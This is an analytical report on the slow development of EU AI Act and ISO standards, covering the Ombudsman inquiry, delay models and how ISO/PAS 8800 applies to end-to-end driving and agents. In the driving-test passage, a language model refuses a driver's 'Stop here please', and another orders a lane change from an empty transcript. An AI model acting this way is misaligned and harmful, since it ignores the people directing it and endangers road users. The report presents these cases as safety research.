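The Commission's approach would have spared companies from having to meet requirements without standards, at least until the final dates. But it would have made planning difficult, since a company might have had only six months' notice. It would also have let a private committee's progress influence when a public law took effect, and companies with employees on that committee would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid both problems. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to meet the requirements without them in December 2027, as they would have in August 2026 without the postponement.

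The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and to the late establishment of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Together these had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Faster work by JTC 21 would therefore have removed only one of the stated reasons.

The amendment may also reduce the number of companies that need the standards. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI meant only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

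According to the text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The Parliament's briefing on the AI Act gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted the regulation, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk requirements would have started to apply.

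### The Ombudsman's inquiry

While JTC 21 was working under the new rules, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was investigating how closely the Commission supervised it. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained in July 2025 about the secrecy of the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025.

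The European Commission argued in its February 2026 reply that a draft standard is not yet law, and that the Court's disclosure ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* covers a standard only once the Commission has cited it. It also argued that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The standards bodies' code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what at meetings, or whom the speaker works for, unless the speaker agrees or the official minutes include it. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. CEN-CENELEC told the inquiry that it had nevertheless done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

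Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest in the outcome, but not against naming their employers, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

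The European Ombudsman was not fully satisfied. She noted in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require more openness.

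The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, meaning a failure by an EU institution to meet the standards of good administration. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three grounds: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more.

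She still made a series of suggestions for more transparency. The headline of a news item two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), makes this sound like a firm request, but according to the summary she only encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to promote more openness at the standards bodies. Her suggestions are not binding on the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so the experts' employers can stay secret unless the standards bodies change their own rules.

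The Commission told the Ombudsman that any stakeholder can read a draft and comment on it during the public enquiry. This argument has become weaker since October 2025, because under the shortened procedure those comments cannot change the text before it becomes law.

### The requested standards in December 2026

In October 2026 the European Parliament described EN 18286 as the only cited standard and the others as still in development. The shortcut had therefore not yet produced a standard with legal effect.

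The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, shows how the schedule slipped. In 2025 JTC 21 split it into two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. It expected to send the first part to enquiry on 23 January 2026 and the second on 11 February.

The committee divided the text again, into separate parts for logging, human oversight and transparency. BSI made the logging part public on 28 May as *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), about four months late. DIN, the German standards body, released its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 5 June. Human oversight became a separate project on 29 May, according to DIN's project record, and DIN published that draft on 7 August. The transparency part was still in development in July.

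Dividing a draft lets the finished parts go ahead without waiting for the rest. It also gives the committee more texts to keep consistent, and consistency was one of the problems the Commission had found in its February 2025 review. JTC 21 set up a forum in 2025 to look for gaps and overlaps between its drafts.

It is less clear what happened to the work on accuracy and robustness. The earlier Part 2 covered both, according to DIN's record, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), the Luxembourg government's list of the committee's main projects, shows Part 2 as a transparency standard and includes no general draft on accuracy or robustness. The list covers only major standards, so the work may be continuing under another number. If it is not, hiring software could lack a suitable accuracy standard, because the remaining European draft on accuracy is about computer vision.

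The same list shows that a technical report meant to help companies prepare while they waited for the standards was also unfinished in July 2026.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft must enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the high-risk requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027. With the shortcut, the deadline for entering enquiry moves to between mid-March and early May 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it as well.

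The table gives the latest recorded stage of each requested standard, along with the two international drafts that support them.

| Subject | AI Act article | Draft or standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development; draft had been due in mid-December 2025 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development; working draft had been due by early 2026 |
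| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development; working draft had been due by early 2026 |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft open to comment from 28 May 2026 |
| Record keeping | 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 (international) | Enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 10 February 2026; still in development in July |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft open to comment from 7 August 2026 |
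| Accuracy | 15(3) | General draft, formerly in prEN 18229-2 | Not in the July 2026 list |
| Accuracy, computer vision | 15(3) | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Accuracy, language software | 15(3) | ISO/IEC 23282 (international) | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | General draft, formerly in prEN 18229-2 | Not in the July 2026 list |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development; team rewriting it in December 2025 |
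| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited, with legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development; enquiry had been due by February 2026 |

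## Why the two processes took so long

ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months from registration to publication, and EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the Commission's first request to citation. These similar totals cover different stages. The ISO count starts after the committee had accepted a proposal, while the European count starts before JTC 21 had agreed to write its own quality management standard. The European count also ends with a legal check that ISO/PAS 8800 did not have to undergo. EN 18286 took 38 months from the first request to publication.

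The documents also differ in length and in how they are approved. ISO/PAS 8800 has 172 pages and needed a simple majority in one ballot. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has about 55 pages, but a European standard normally needs two rounds of national voting.

At 41 months, EN 18286 is also the quickest of the European standards so far. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six other main drafts had not started their enquiries when EN 18286 finished its own in January 2026. The European average will therefore be longer than 41 months.

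### Where the days went

The known dates are enough to divide each project roughly into stages. The figures for European comments, editing and translation are estimates based on staff and national committees taking their normal seven weeks.

| Phase | ISO/PAS 8800 (days) | EN 18286 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching an agreed draft | 1,061 | 876 |
| Preparing the ballot or enquiry | 15 | 16 |
| Ballot, or enquiry and formal vote | 56 | 140 |
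| Dealing with enquiry comments | None | About 35 |
| Editing and translation before the final vote | None | About 49 |
| Publication after the vote | 58 | Up to 43 |
| Commission check and citation | None | At least 82 |
| **Total** | **1,190** | **1,241** |

Drafting and agreement took 89% of the time for ISO/PAS 8800 and 73% for EN 18286, counting the work on enquiry comments. For EN 18286, the steps with set lengths (voting, editing and translation) took about 15%, and preparation, publication and citation took the other 11%.

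The ISO figure for drafting is slightly too high because it includes the comment period on the committee draft, which usually lasts at least eight weeks. Counting those weeks as fixed time would lower the share for drafting and agreement to about 84%.

"Drafting and agreement" includes writing, arguing, waiting for the next meeting, and waiting for other people's documents. Outsiders can roughly separate these only for EN 18286. JTC 21 was drafting that standard by the end of August 2024, so up to 15 months passed before the writing began and at least 13 more before the working group agreed on a text. During the first period, the committee was arguing over ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU was still finishing the AI Act.

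Committees are mostly idle during fixed periods. The ISO/IEC Directives, in the copy that Metanorma hosts, restrict formal discussion at meetings while a draft is out to ballot, so members can't use those weeks to negotiate. Translation did not delay EN 18286, but people who waited for the German text commented too late for the European enquiry. DIN published its German and English edition of the enquiry draft on 20 February 2026, four weeks after the enquiry had closed, and took comments until 20 April, when the formal vote had probably already begun.

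Standards bodies have tried shortening the fixed steps before. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) quotes the IEC's 1994 annual report, which said that approval and publication had become 60% faster while the time for drafting had "remained substantially the same". Cutting the time for everything except drafting and agreement by 60% would have shortened the work on ISO/PAS 8800 by about two and a half months and on EN 18286 by about six and a half.

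### How long standards usually take

Neither document took unusually long compared with the standards bodies' own figures. In its 1991 annual report, the IEC put its average development time at 87 months. By 1999 it was reporting as a success that 20% of its standards took less than three years. CEN-CENELEC estimated three to five years for a European standard, and ISO's 2024 rules allowed up to 45 months.

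EN 18286 was therefore near the quick end of the European range. The first deadline, which allowed 23 months, was the unusual part. ISO/PAS 8800 took much longer than the SOTIF specification, also a PAS, but it has more than three times as many pages.

The IEC figures are old and cover full standards for electrical products, but they show that a delay of several years needs no explanation specific to AI. Smith, the editor of the draft that became EN 18286, gives a clearer example. By 2025, the revision of EN 197-1, the European cement standard, had been under way for more than a decade, even though cement is a mature technology with well-established tests.

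### Which explanations fit both cases

Seven explanations are plausible, and the two projects give each of them a crude test.

| Explanation | ISO/PAS 8800 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot and comment rules | Present, but minor | Present, larger but still secondary |
| Committee size | Experts from 17 countries | Hundreds of experts across JTC 21 |
| Labour that the standards body does not pay for | Present | Present; officials reported a shortage of expertise |
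| Conflicting commercial interests | No public evidence | Present, over ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Missing measurement science | Present | Minor here, but serious for its sister standards |
| Unfinished related documents | ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management draft |
| A changing law | Absent | Present for almost 14 months |

Committee size explains less of the delay than it seems to. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes it as the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen. The vehicle group drew on half as many countries, yet both documents took more than three years to reach publication. A working group writes each text, so most of JTC 21's members did not take part in the drafting. Size probably matters more once a draft circulates, as it did when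 the trustworthiness draft drew more than 2,000 comments.

Both processes had the same labour problem. ISO, CEN and CENELEC do not employ the experts who write their standards, so the experts or their employers pay for the time and travel. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium or large company using such standards spends $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it belongs to. Companies with no strong interest in the outcome have little reason to pay that, so the work falls to a small number of people, who often have an interest to protect. European Commission officials blamed the JTC 21 delays largely on a shortage of expertise. There is no comparable statement about the ISO group, so how much a shortage slowed ISO/PAS 8800 is a guess.

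*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the missing science. A standard normally specifies a test that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result. But the same AI model can give different answers to the same input, and small changes in the data can greatly reduce its performance. A committee therefore has to decide how much variation is acceptable before it can define a test. Bisconti and Galisai also argue that a general standard cannot set one error limit for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards describe the methods and that each sector set its own limits.

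The unsolved measurement problem is a good explanation for why the European drafts on accuracy, robustness and bias are unfinished. It is a weak one for EN 18286, which mainly describes procedures and probably came first partly for that reason. ISO/PAS 8800 needed the measurement science more, but it leaves the thresholds to each company. Both documents came out without solving the measurement problem, so it affected their requirements at least as much as their timing.

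Both committees also depended on other documents, but each published before a document it relied on was finished. Unfinished documents may have caused more delay earlier, when the vehicle group was planning to build on the cross-industry report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

The changing law affected only the European project. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission found in May 2024, a year after the request, that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. A stable law would have let the Commission reach that view earlier, but the ISO group had no such law to follow and still took as long.

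Scarce labour, missing science and unfinished documents are therefore the substantial causes of delay that both projects shared. Commercial conflict may be another, but the evidence for it comes only from Europe. Economists have studied commercial conflict more closely than the other causes.

### Waiting for a rival to give in

Farrell and Simcoe published their model of consensus in 2012. It treats standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal until one gives up. The model makes these assumptions:

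- Two sponsors each have one proposal. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's.
- The two qualities are independent draws from the same range, which both sponsors know.
- The sponsors cannot merge their proposals or pay each other to concede.
- Nobody gains anything until one side concedes, and later gains are worth less than earlier ones.
- Both sponsors would rather have either proposal than no standard.
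- Both gain more from a better standard, but the sponsor of the chosen proposal gets the larger share.

Each sponsor continually weighs what it loses by waiting a little longer against the chance that its rival is about to give up. Having a better proposal makes winning worth more to a sponsor but doesn't change the value of conceding, because the rival's proposal then becomes the standard. Sponsors with better proposals therefore hold out longer, and the committee ends up with the better proposal.

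The formula for when a sponsor with quality *q* concedes is:

*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × [ln *μ* − ln *K*(*q*)]

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *μ* is the average quality of proposals. *K*(*q*) is the same average with every proposal worse than *q* counted as zero. Vested interest, *v*, is the difference between the winner's share and the loser's, divided by the loser's share. If both get the same share, *v* is zero and the weaker side concedes at once.

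Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the winner's share is twice the loser's (so *v* = 1), and the discount rate is 10% a year. With *q* as a fraction of 100, the formula becomes *t* = −10 × ln(1 − *q*²) years. The table compares waiting with tossing a coin on the first day. The last two columns show the quality of the chosen standard, discounted for the delay.

| Quality of the two proposals | Weaker side concedes after | Value if they wait | Average value of a coin toss |
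|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 80 | 5 weeks | 79 | 45 |
| 60 and 80 | 4 years 5 months | 51 | 70 |
| Average over all possible pairs | Varies | 53 | 50 |

If one proposal is poor, its sponsor gives up quickly and waiting works very well. If both are good, each sponsor has reason to hold out for years. The committee still picks the proposal worth 80, but by then the delay has made it worth less than the one worth 60 would have been on the first day.

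Averaged over all pairs, waiting is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the committee could identify the better proposal immediately, the average would be 67, or 17 points more than the coin toss, but the delay removes about 13 of those points. With a stronger vested interest, where the winner gets three times the loser's share, the average value of waiting falls to 46, below the coin toss's 50. In this example, the coin toss becomes better once the winner's share is more than about 2.4 times the loser's.

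Farrell and Simcoe found that a mixture can do better than either. A neutral party lets the sponsors hold out for a while and then, if neither has conceded, picks at random. In the example with *v* = 1, the best time to pick is after about 14 months. Any proposal below 33 has dropped out by then, and the average value rises to 57. The neutral party doesn't need to know anything about the technology. In practice it could be a government agency with a deadline, a member without a stake who holds the deciding vote, or a customer large enough to choose for the market.

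The discount rate does not affect any of these values. If each month of delay hurts the sponsors twice as much, they hold out for half as long and lose the same amount. In the model, more frequent meetings are also unlikely to help much, because the sponsors are waiting for each other to give up rather than for a chance to meet. Additional rival proposals do lengthen the expected wait, since all but one sponsor must concede.

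### Commercial conflict in internet standards

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, measured this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", and the chair judges whether a group has reached it, much as an ISO committee chair does. In the 1990s the IETF changed from a mostly academic organisation to a commercial one. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

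The data cover 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe counted the days from each draft's first submission to its last revision. He also calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio for each working group, which is the share of organisations on its mailing list over the previous year that had commercial internet addresses.

Companies may join the groups with the hardest technical problems, so a simple comparison of commercial and academic groups would be misleading. Simcoe dealt with this by comparing standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Commercial conflict should therefore slow only the standards, while ordinary causes of delay, such as a difficult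 subject or an overworked chair, should slow both types of document.

The standards took longer than the other papers, and each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the difference. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months for a typical standard.

The estimate is 5.4 days per point when documents are compared only within the same working group, and 4.2 when only standards are included. A method that corrects for drafts switching type gives 12.3, but with a wide margin of error. Over 30 points, these figures imply anything from four months to a year. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing new products, and small or absent for the older routing standards.

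Simcoe did not show that the extra time was wasted. In earlier versions of the study, standards that took longer also received more citations, but perhaps only because people argue more about important standards and also cite them more.

The average IETF standard took 774 days, and even papers that nobody had much reason to oppose took 595. Commercial conflict helps explain why the IETF became slower, but most of the time it took had nothing to do with conflict.

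### From internet protocols to safety standards

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the model, with two rival options and companies that had a stake in one of them. The Commission helped settle it, as the model implies an outsider should, but judged the international standard on its content instead of choosing at random. The committee also reused parts of that standard in its own, an option the model does not include.

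The main difference is that safety committees can compromise more easily than internet standards committees. Two internet protocols may be incompatible, so a committee often has to choose between them, although Farrell and Simcoe describe a committee on modem standards that ended a deadlock by including both. A safety committee can nearly always agree on vaguer wording. If one company wants a limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 and another wants one in 1,000, the committee can require "a justified limit". Conflict may therefore lead to vague requirements instead of a long delay, and a study that measures only how long standards take would miss this effect.

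The assumption that everyone wants some standard is also doubtful for safety. A company that needs a common protocol to sell its modems loses money while the committee argues, but one facing a new testing requirement may save money until the committee agrees. In that case it has no reason to concede, and delays could be longer than the model predicts. The model also counts only the sponsors' gains. It leaves out the harm that a late or weak standard does to people such as pedestrians and job applicants, who have no proposal to concede.

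Simcoe's own theory is more favourable to delay. In his model, the technology improves while the committee deliberates, and members can offer each other concessions, so some waiting is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive only if members have private stakes and concessions are costly. The model fits machine learning in one respect, because a committee that waits for a reliable way to measure robustness may write a better standard. But waiting helps only if the method arrives, and ISO/PAS 8800 came out without a method for setting error limits.

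Simcoe's figure of 7.8 days should not be applied to either project. It comes from one organisation, the IETF, during the unusual years when the internet was becoming commercial, and it measures the effect of a change in membership, which nobody has tracked for JTC 21 or the ISO group. The only estimate of how much conflict delayed EN 18286 is Corporate Europe Observatory's "more than a year", part of which overlaps with the wait for the final Act, and there is no estimate for ISO/PAS 8800. Simcoe's study was possible because the IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists in a public archive, and ISO has no equivalent.

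## Whether the requirements were out of date when they appeared

A committee can work on a standard for years and still publish something current if it keeps updating the text until shortly before publication. Content age, the time since the technical text was last open to change, is therefore a more useful measure than the time spent drafting. It begins to increase before publication and continues until a new edition comes out.

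### How old the text is

The ballot draft of ISO/PAS 8800 is dated 6 August 2024. ISO kept the same clauses in the published edition and changed only a few words in the headings, so the technical content probably stopped changing that August. It could have changed until about 17 October at the latest, when ISO recorded the draft as moving to publication. Counting from October would take about ten weeks off each age in the table.

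| Date | Event | Content age |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | Publication | 4 months |
| 10 February 2026 | ISO marks the document for revision | 1 year 6 months |
| 7 October 2026 | Projects for the replacement enter the work programme | 2 years 2 months |
| May 2029 | Replacement, if it takes 39 months from the revision decision | 4 years 9 months |
| January 2030 | Replacement, if it takes 39 months from October 2026 | 5 years 5 months |
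| 13 December 2030 | ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit | 6 years 4 months |

The dates in 2029 and January 2030 are not forecasts, but show when the revision would appear if it took as long as the first edition. January 2030 is the fairer comparison, because the first edition's 39 months also ran from the project's registration. The committee has a text to start from, which should save time, but the replacement is a full International Standard and has to pass an enquiry that the first edition skipped.

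ISO/PAS 8800 was reasonably up to date when it came out, since four months is not old for a standard. The figures are minimum ages, though, because a passage that the working group wrote in 2022 and never revised counts as no older than the rest.

EN 18286 was a little older when it gained legal effect. Judging by the normal time for editing and translation before a formal vote, JTC 21 could change the text until about the end of February 2026. The content was therefore about seven and a half months old when citation took effect in October, and it will be about 21 months old when companies have to comply in December 2027.

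The October 2025 shortcut doesn't make standards more current when they are published. It brings publication forward, but it also fixes the text earlier, when the enquiry opens. The text of a standard that takes the shortcut would be roughly three to six months old at publication, compared with about five months for EN 18286, which took the ordinary route.

### Three kinds of requirement

Age does harm only if the technology has changed in a way that matters to the requirement. It therefore helps to sort requirements by what they ask for:

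- a process to follow, such as linking every safety requirement to the data that supports it
- a property to measure, such as how much accuracy a detector loses in fog
- a named technique or a numerical threshold, such as a particular attack to test against or a maximum loss of 1%

Techniques and thresholds should age fastest, because researchers replace the techniques and better models make old limits too easy to meet. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness standards under the AI Act, warns that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Properties should last longer, since people will want to know how a system copes with fog whatever kind of model it uses. Processes should last longest, because they depend mostly on how companies organise their work.

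The table tries this out on real clauses.

| Clause or document | Kind | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 8: assurance argument | Process | Applies to any trained system |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 14.8.3: retraining and reapproval | Process | Applies if the manufacturer controls the retraining |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 9.5.4: restricting insufficient outputs | Property | Needs an output that engineers can define and check |
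| ISO/PAS 8800, Annex G: saliency maps, transfer learning, distillation | Techniques | Optional, so engineers can ignore any that date |
| EN 18286: planned changes and substantial modifications | Process | Applies if the provider can foresee the changes |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1: overview of robustness assessment | Properties and techniques | Basic measures still work, but only neural networks are covered |
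| ISO/IEC 24029-2: formal methods | Techniques | Gives proofs, but only under restrictive assumptions |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3: adversarial attacks and changed data | Techniques | Still planned in 2025 |

ISO made its techniques optional, which avoided the fastest way for the standard to go out of date. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. If engineers find a better method, they can use it without waiting for the committee to reopen the standard, as they would have to if saliency maps were compulsory.

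The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, has a different weakness: it is too general for an engineer to work out which tests to run. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 sorts tests into statistical ones that measure a drop in performance, formal ones that prove a result mathematically, and empirical ones that rely on experiments and expert judgement. These categories are still current, but the series treats all neural networks alike, whatever their design or use.

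The European draft on computer vision accuracy, prEN 18281, has not reached public enquiry, so outsiders can judge only its subject. An accuracy standard has to consist mostly of properties and ways to measure them, which should last fairly well. Its scope may become outdated sooner, because JTC 21 covers images in this draft and leaves language software to ISO/IEC 23282, while a single model can now read an X-ray and write the report. The provider of such a model would need both documents and some way of combining them.

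The table also shows, surprisingly, that process requirements can fail badly. Two of the three work only if the company following them controls the model or can foresee how it will change. An engineer can replace an outdated threshold with a newer number, but there is no obvious substitute for a process that assumes control the company doesn't have. This problem has come up with both driving systems and AI agents.

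### From separate modules to end-to-end driving

A conventional automated car works in stages. A perception module lists the objects around the car, other modules predict their movements and plan a path, and a controller steers. An end-to-end network is a single trained model that turns sensor data into a path or a steering command, so it may never produce a list of pedestrians. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes in words, such as a passenger's request, and can describe what it is doing.

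The idea of end-to-end driving predates ISO/PAS 8800. Salay and colleagues advised against it in 2017, four years before ISO registered the project. Models that add language came much later. The research system DriveVLM appeared in February 2024, and the British company Wayve presented its LINGO-2 model that April. ISO's ballot draft followed in August, and Waymo's EMMA came out at the end of October, after the ballot had closed. In April 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reported a "growing convergence" between large vision-language models and end-to-end driving systems.

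The committee had seven years' notice of end-to-end networks but chose not to set detailed requirements for them. It could not have covered models that combine driving with language, because it had only about six months' notice of them.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that ISO counts any vehicle function, or part of one, as an AI system if it uses at least one AI model. This definition covers a single network that does all the driving, but ISO's methods fit such a network less well than the definition does.

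| Part of ISO/PAS 8800 | For an end-to-end or VLA driving system |
|---|---|
| Clauses 7 and 8: lifecycle and assurance argument | Still apply |
| Clause 9: safety requirements | Applies to the car's behaviour, but is hard to apply to pedestrian detection inside the network |
| Clause 10: architecture | Applies, with more weight on independent safeguards |
| Clause 11: data | Applies if the manufacturer controls the training data |
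| 12.5.2 and 12.5.3: testing the AI component | Assume a component that engineers can test alone |
| 12.5.7: validating the AI system | Still applies |
| Clause 13: safety analysis | Still applies |
| Clause 14: operation | Still applies |
| Annex F: software units in a neural network (informative) | Assumes that engineers can divide the network into meaningful units |

Safety analysis carries over well to end-to-end driving systems because some of its methods don't require separate modules. In one of these, STPA, analysts model the car as a set of control loops and look for commands that would be dangerous in a given situation. Braking too late, for example, is dangerous whether one network or five modules made the decision. *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts the method to end-to-end systems, and ISO had already included a worked STPA example in Annex E.

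Monitoring during operation also carries over. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications while it runs and keeps a log linking each verdict to a safety goal. The paper presents this as a way to help meet ISO's clauses on operational monitoring. Such a monitor doesn't need to see inside the network, but it needs a rule it can check. For example, it can check whether an end-to-end system keeps two seconds behind the car in front, provided that another sensor measures the distance.

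The assumption of separate components comes partly from ISO 26262, which explicitly requires evidence for each software component, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Someone assessing a single driving network can treat the whole network as one unit, but then testing the unit amounts to testing how the system drives.

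In BMW's three-sensor braking example, counting each sensor's misses separately cut the data needed by a factor of about 100. If one network blends all three sensors' data, engineers can't count the misses separately and lose that reduction. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety through driving alone the "Approval Trap", because it would take a large fleet and many years.

Manufacturers have two partial solutions. They can train the network to report pedestrians as well as steer, which gives engineers something to measure, but a correct report doesn't prove that the steering relies on it. They can also keep a separate emergency braking system with its own sensor. Engineers could specify and test that system on its own, so ISO's component clauses would apply to it in full.

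The requirements in Abbaspour and colleagues' worked example, on hands-free motorway driving, depend heavily on the system's architecture. Nearly all of them concern a module that reports whether the car is on an approved road, along with a confidence score. If an end-to-end network determined this internally, an engineer would have no confidence score to compare with the threshold of 0.80.

### What researchers found when they applied the guidance

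The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues is a favourable case for ISO/PAS 8800 because their charge estimator has three inputs, one output and a clearly defined task. They tested it by fault injection, deliberately corrupting the inputs to see how the system responds. In each of 372 cases, they fixed one of 62 bits in the voltage, current or temperature reading at 0 or 1 and compared the model's estimates with the originals.

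Voltage faults caused the largest errors. Fixing bits at 0 corrupted the temperature data more than the other inputs, yet the temperature faults affected the estimates least. Ranking the faults by how much they corrupted the input would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Even for a component simple enough to specify alone, the engineers had to test the model to learn which faults mattered. They used data from a single type of battery cell at room temperature and left testing the monitor for later.

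*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) applied ISO's guidance to a much less favourable case. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a large language model turns the transcript into a driving command. They spoke 30 commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and repeated the test with four language models.

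| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (language model only) | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 51 metres during the shortest of these average delays and almost three kilometres during the longest single delay. These numbers will soon be out of date, since all four models are from 2025 or earlier and a smaller model inside the car could respond faster.

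The agreement scores mean little. The keyword rules matched "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so a model got a point for making the same choice. The individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the speech program returned an empty transcript for a request to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 still ordered a change to the left lane.

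A model that does not stop when told to has an alignment problem. ISO and the AI companies use "alignment" to mean whether a system does what people intend. ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment in only a few short sections. Feakins and colleagues compared the five measures it suggests with current practice. Carmakers can carry out some of them, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Another measure is specifying values, which for a language model usually means giving it written instructions. The researchers consider this untested in safety-critical settings. Reward modelling, which trains a model towards approved behaviour, is expensive, and usually only the model's developer can do it.

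The clause on data has the same problem. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can decide how many pictures taken at dusk to include, but one that buys a general-purpose language model has no control over the training data and may not know what is in it. Feakins and colleagues tried to write a safety argument for the system anyway and found it incomplete at several points, including how a safety monitor would work.

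Thirty commands are enough to prove that a failure is possible, but not to show how common it is. The researchers acknowledge this, and their objection to the guidance doesn't depend on the failure rate.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in a simulator. It argues that earlier methods for machine learning safety cases don't deal with hazards that come from a user's instructions. The car might obey too readily, for example by reversing on request when someone is standing behind it.

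They therefore extended the usual hazard analysis. For nine situations, such as overtaking or turning at a junction, they considered what would happen after a dangerous instruction and what should happen after a safe one. They then wrote two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts suitable ones. Hazard analysis and structured arguments both predate VLA models, and both remained usable with additions.

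Together, the two studies suggest that a revised standard could require developers to measure how often a car wrongly refuses spoken instructions and how often it wrongly obeys them. Reducing one error may increase the other, so developers would have to report both rates, much as makers of medical tests report false negatives and false positives.

### Agents and models that change after approval

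An AI agent is a system that plans a task, uses other software to carry it out and adjusts its plan as it goes, with little human involvement. The hiring-software company could sell one that ranks applicants, books interviews and sends rejections.

Neither the AI Act nor JTC 21's drafts of January 2026 use "agent" as a separate category. Nannini and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because a law that defines AI systems by what they do needs no new definition each time the designs change. Their co-author Smith edited the draft of EN 18286, so the paper partly defends its authors' own work. But the argument is sound for most processes. A hiring agent needs a compliance strategy, monitoring and incident reports as much as a simple ranking program does, and the risk management draft tells providers to consider how autonomous their system is.

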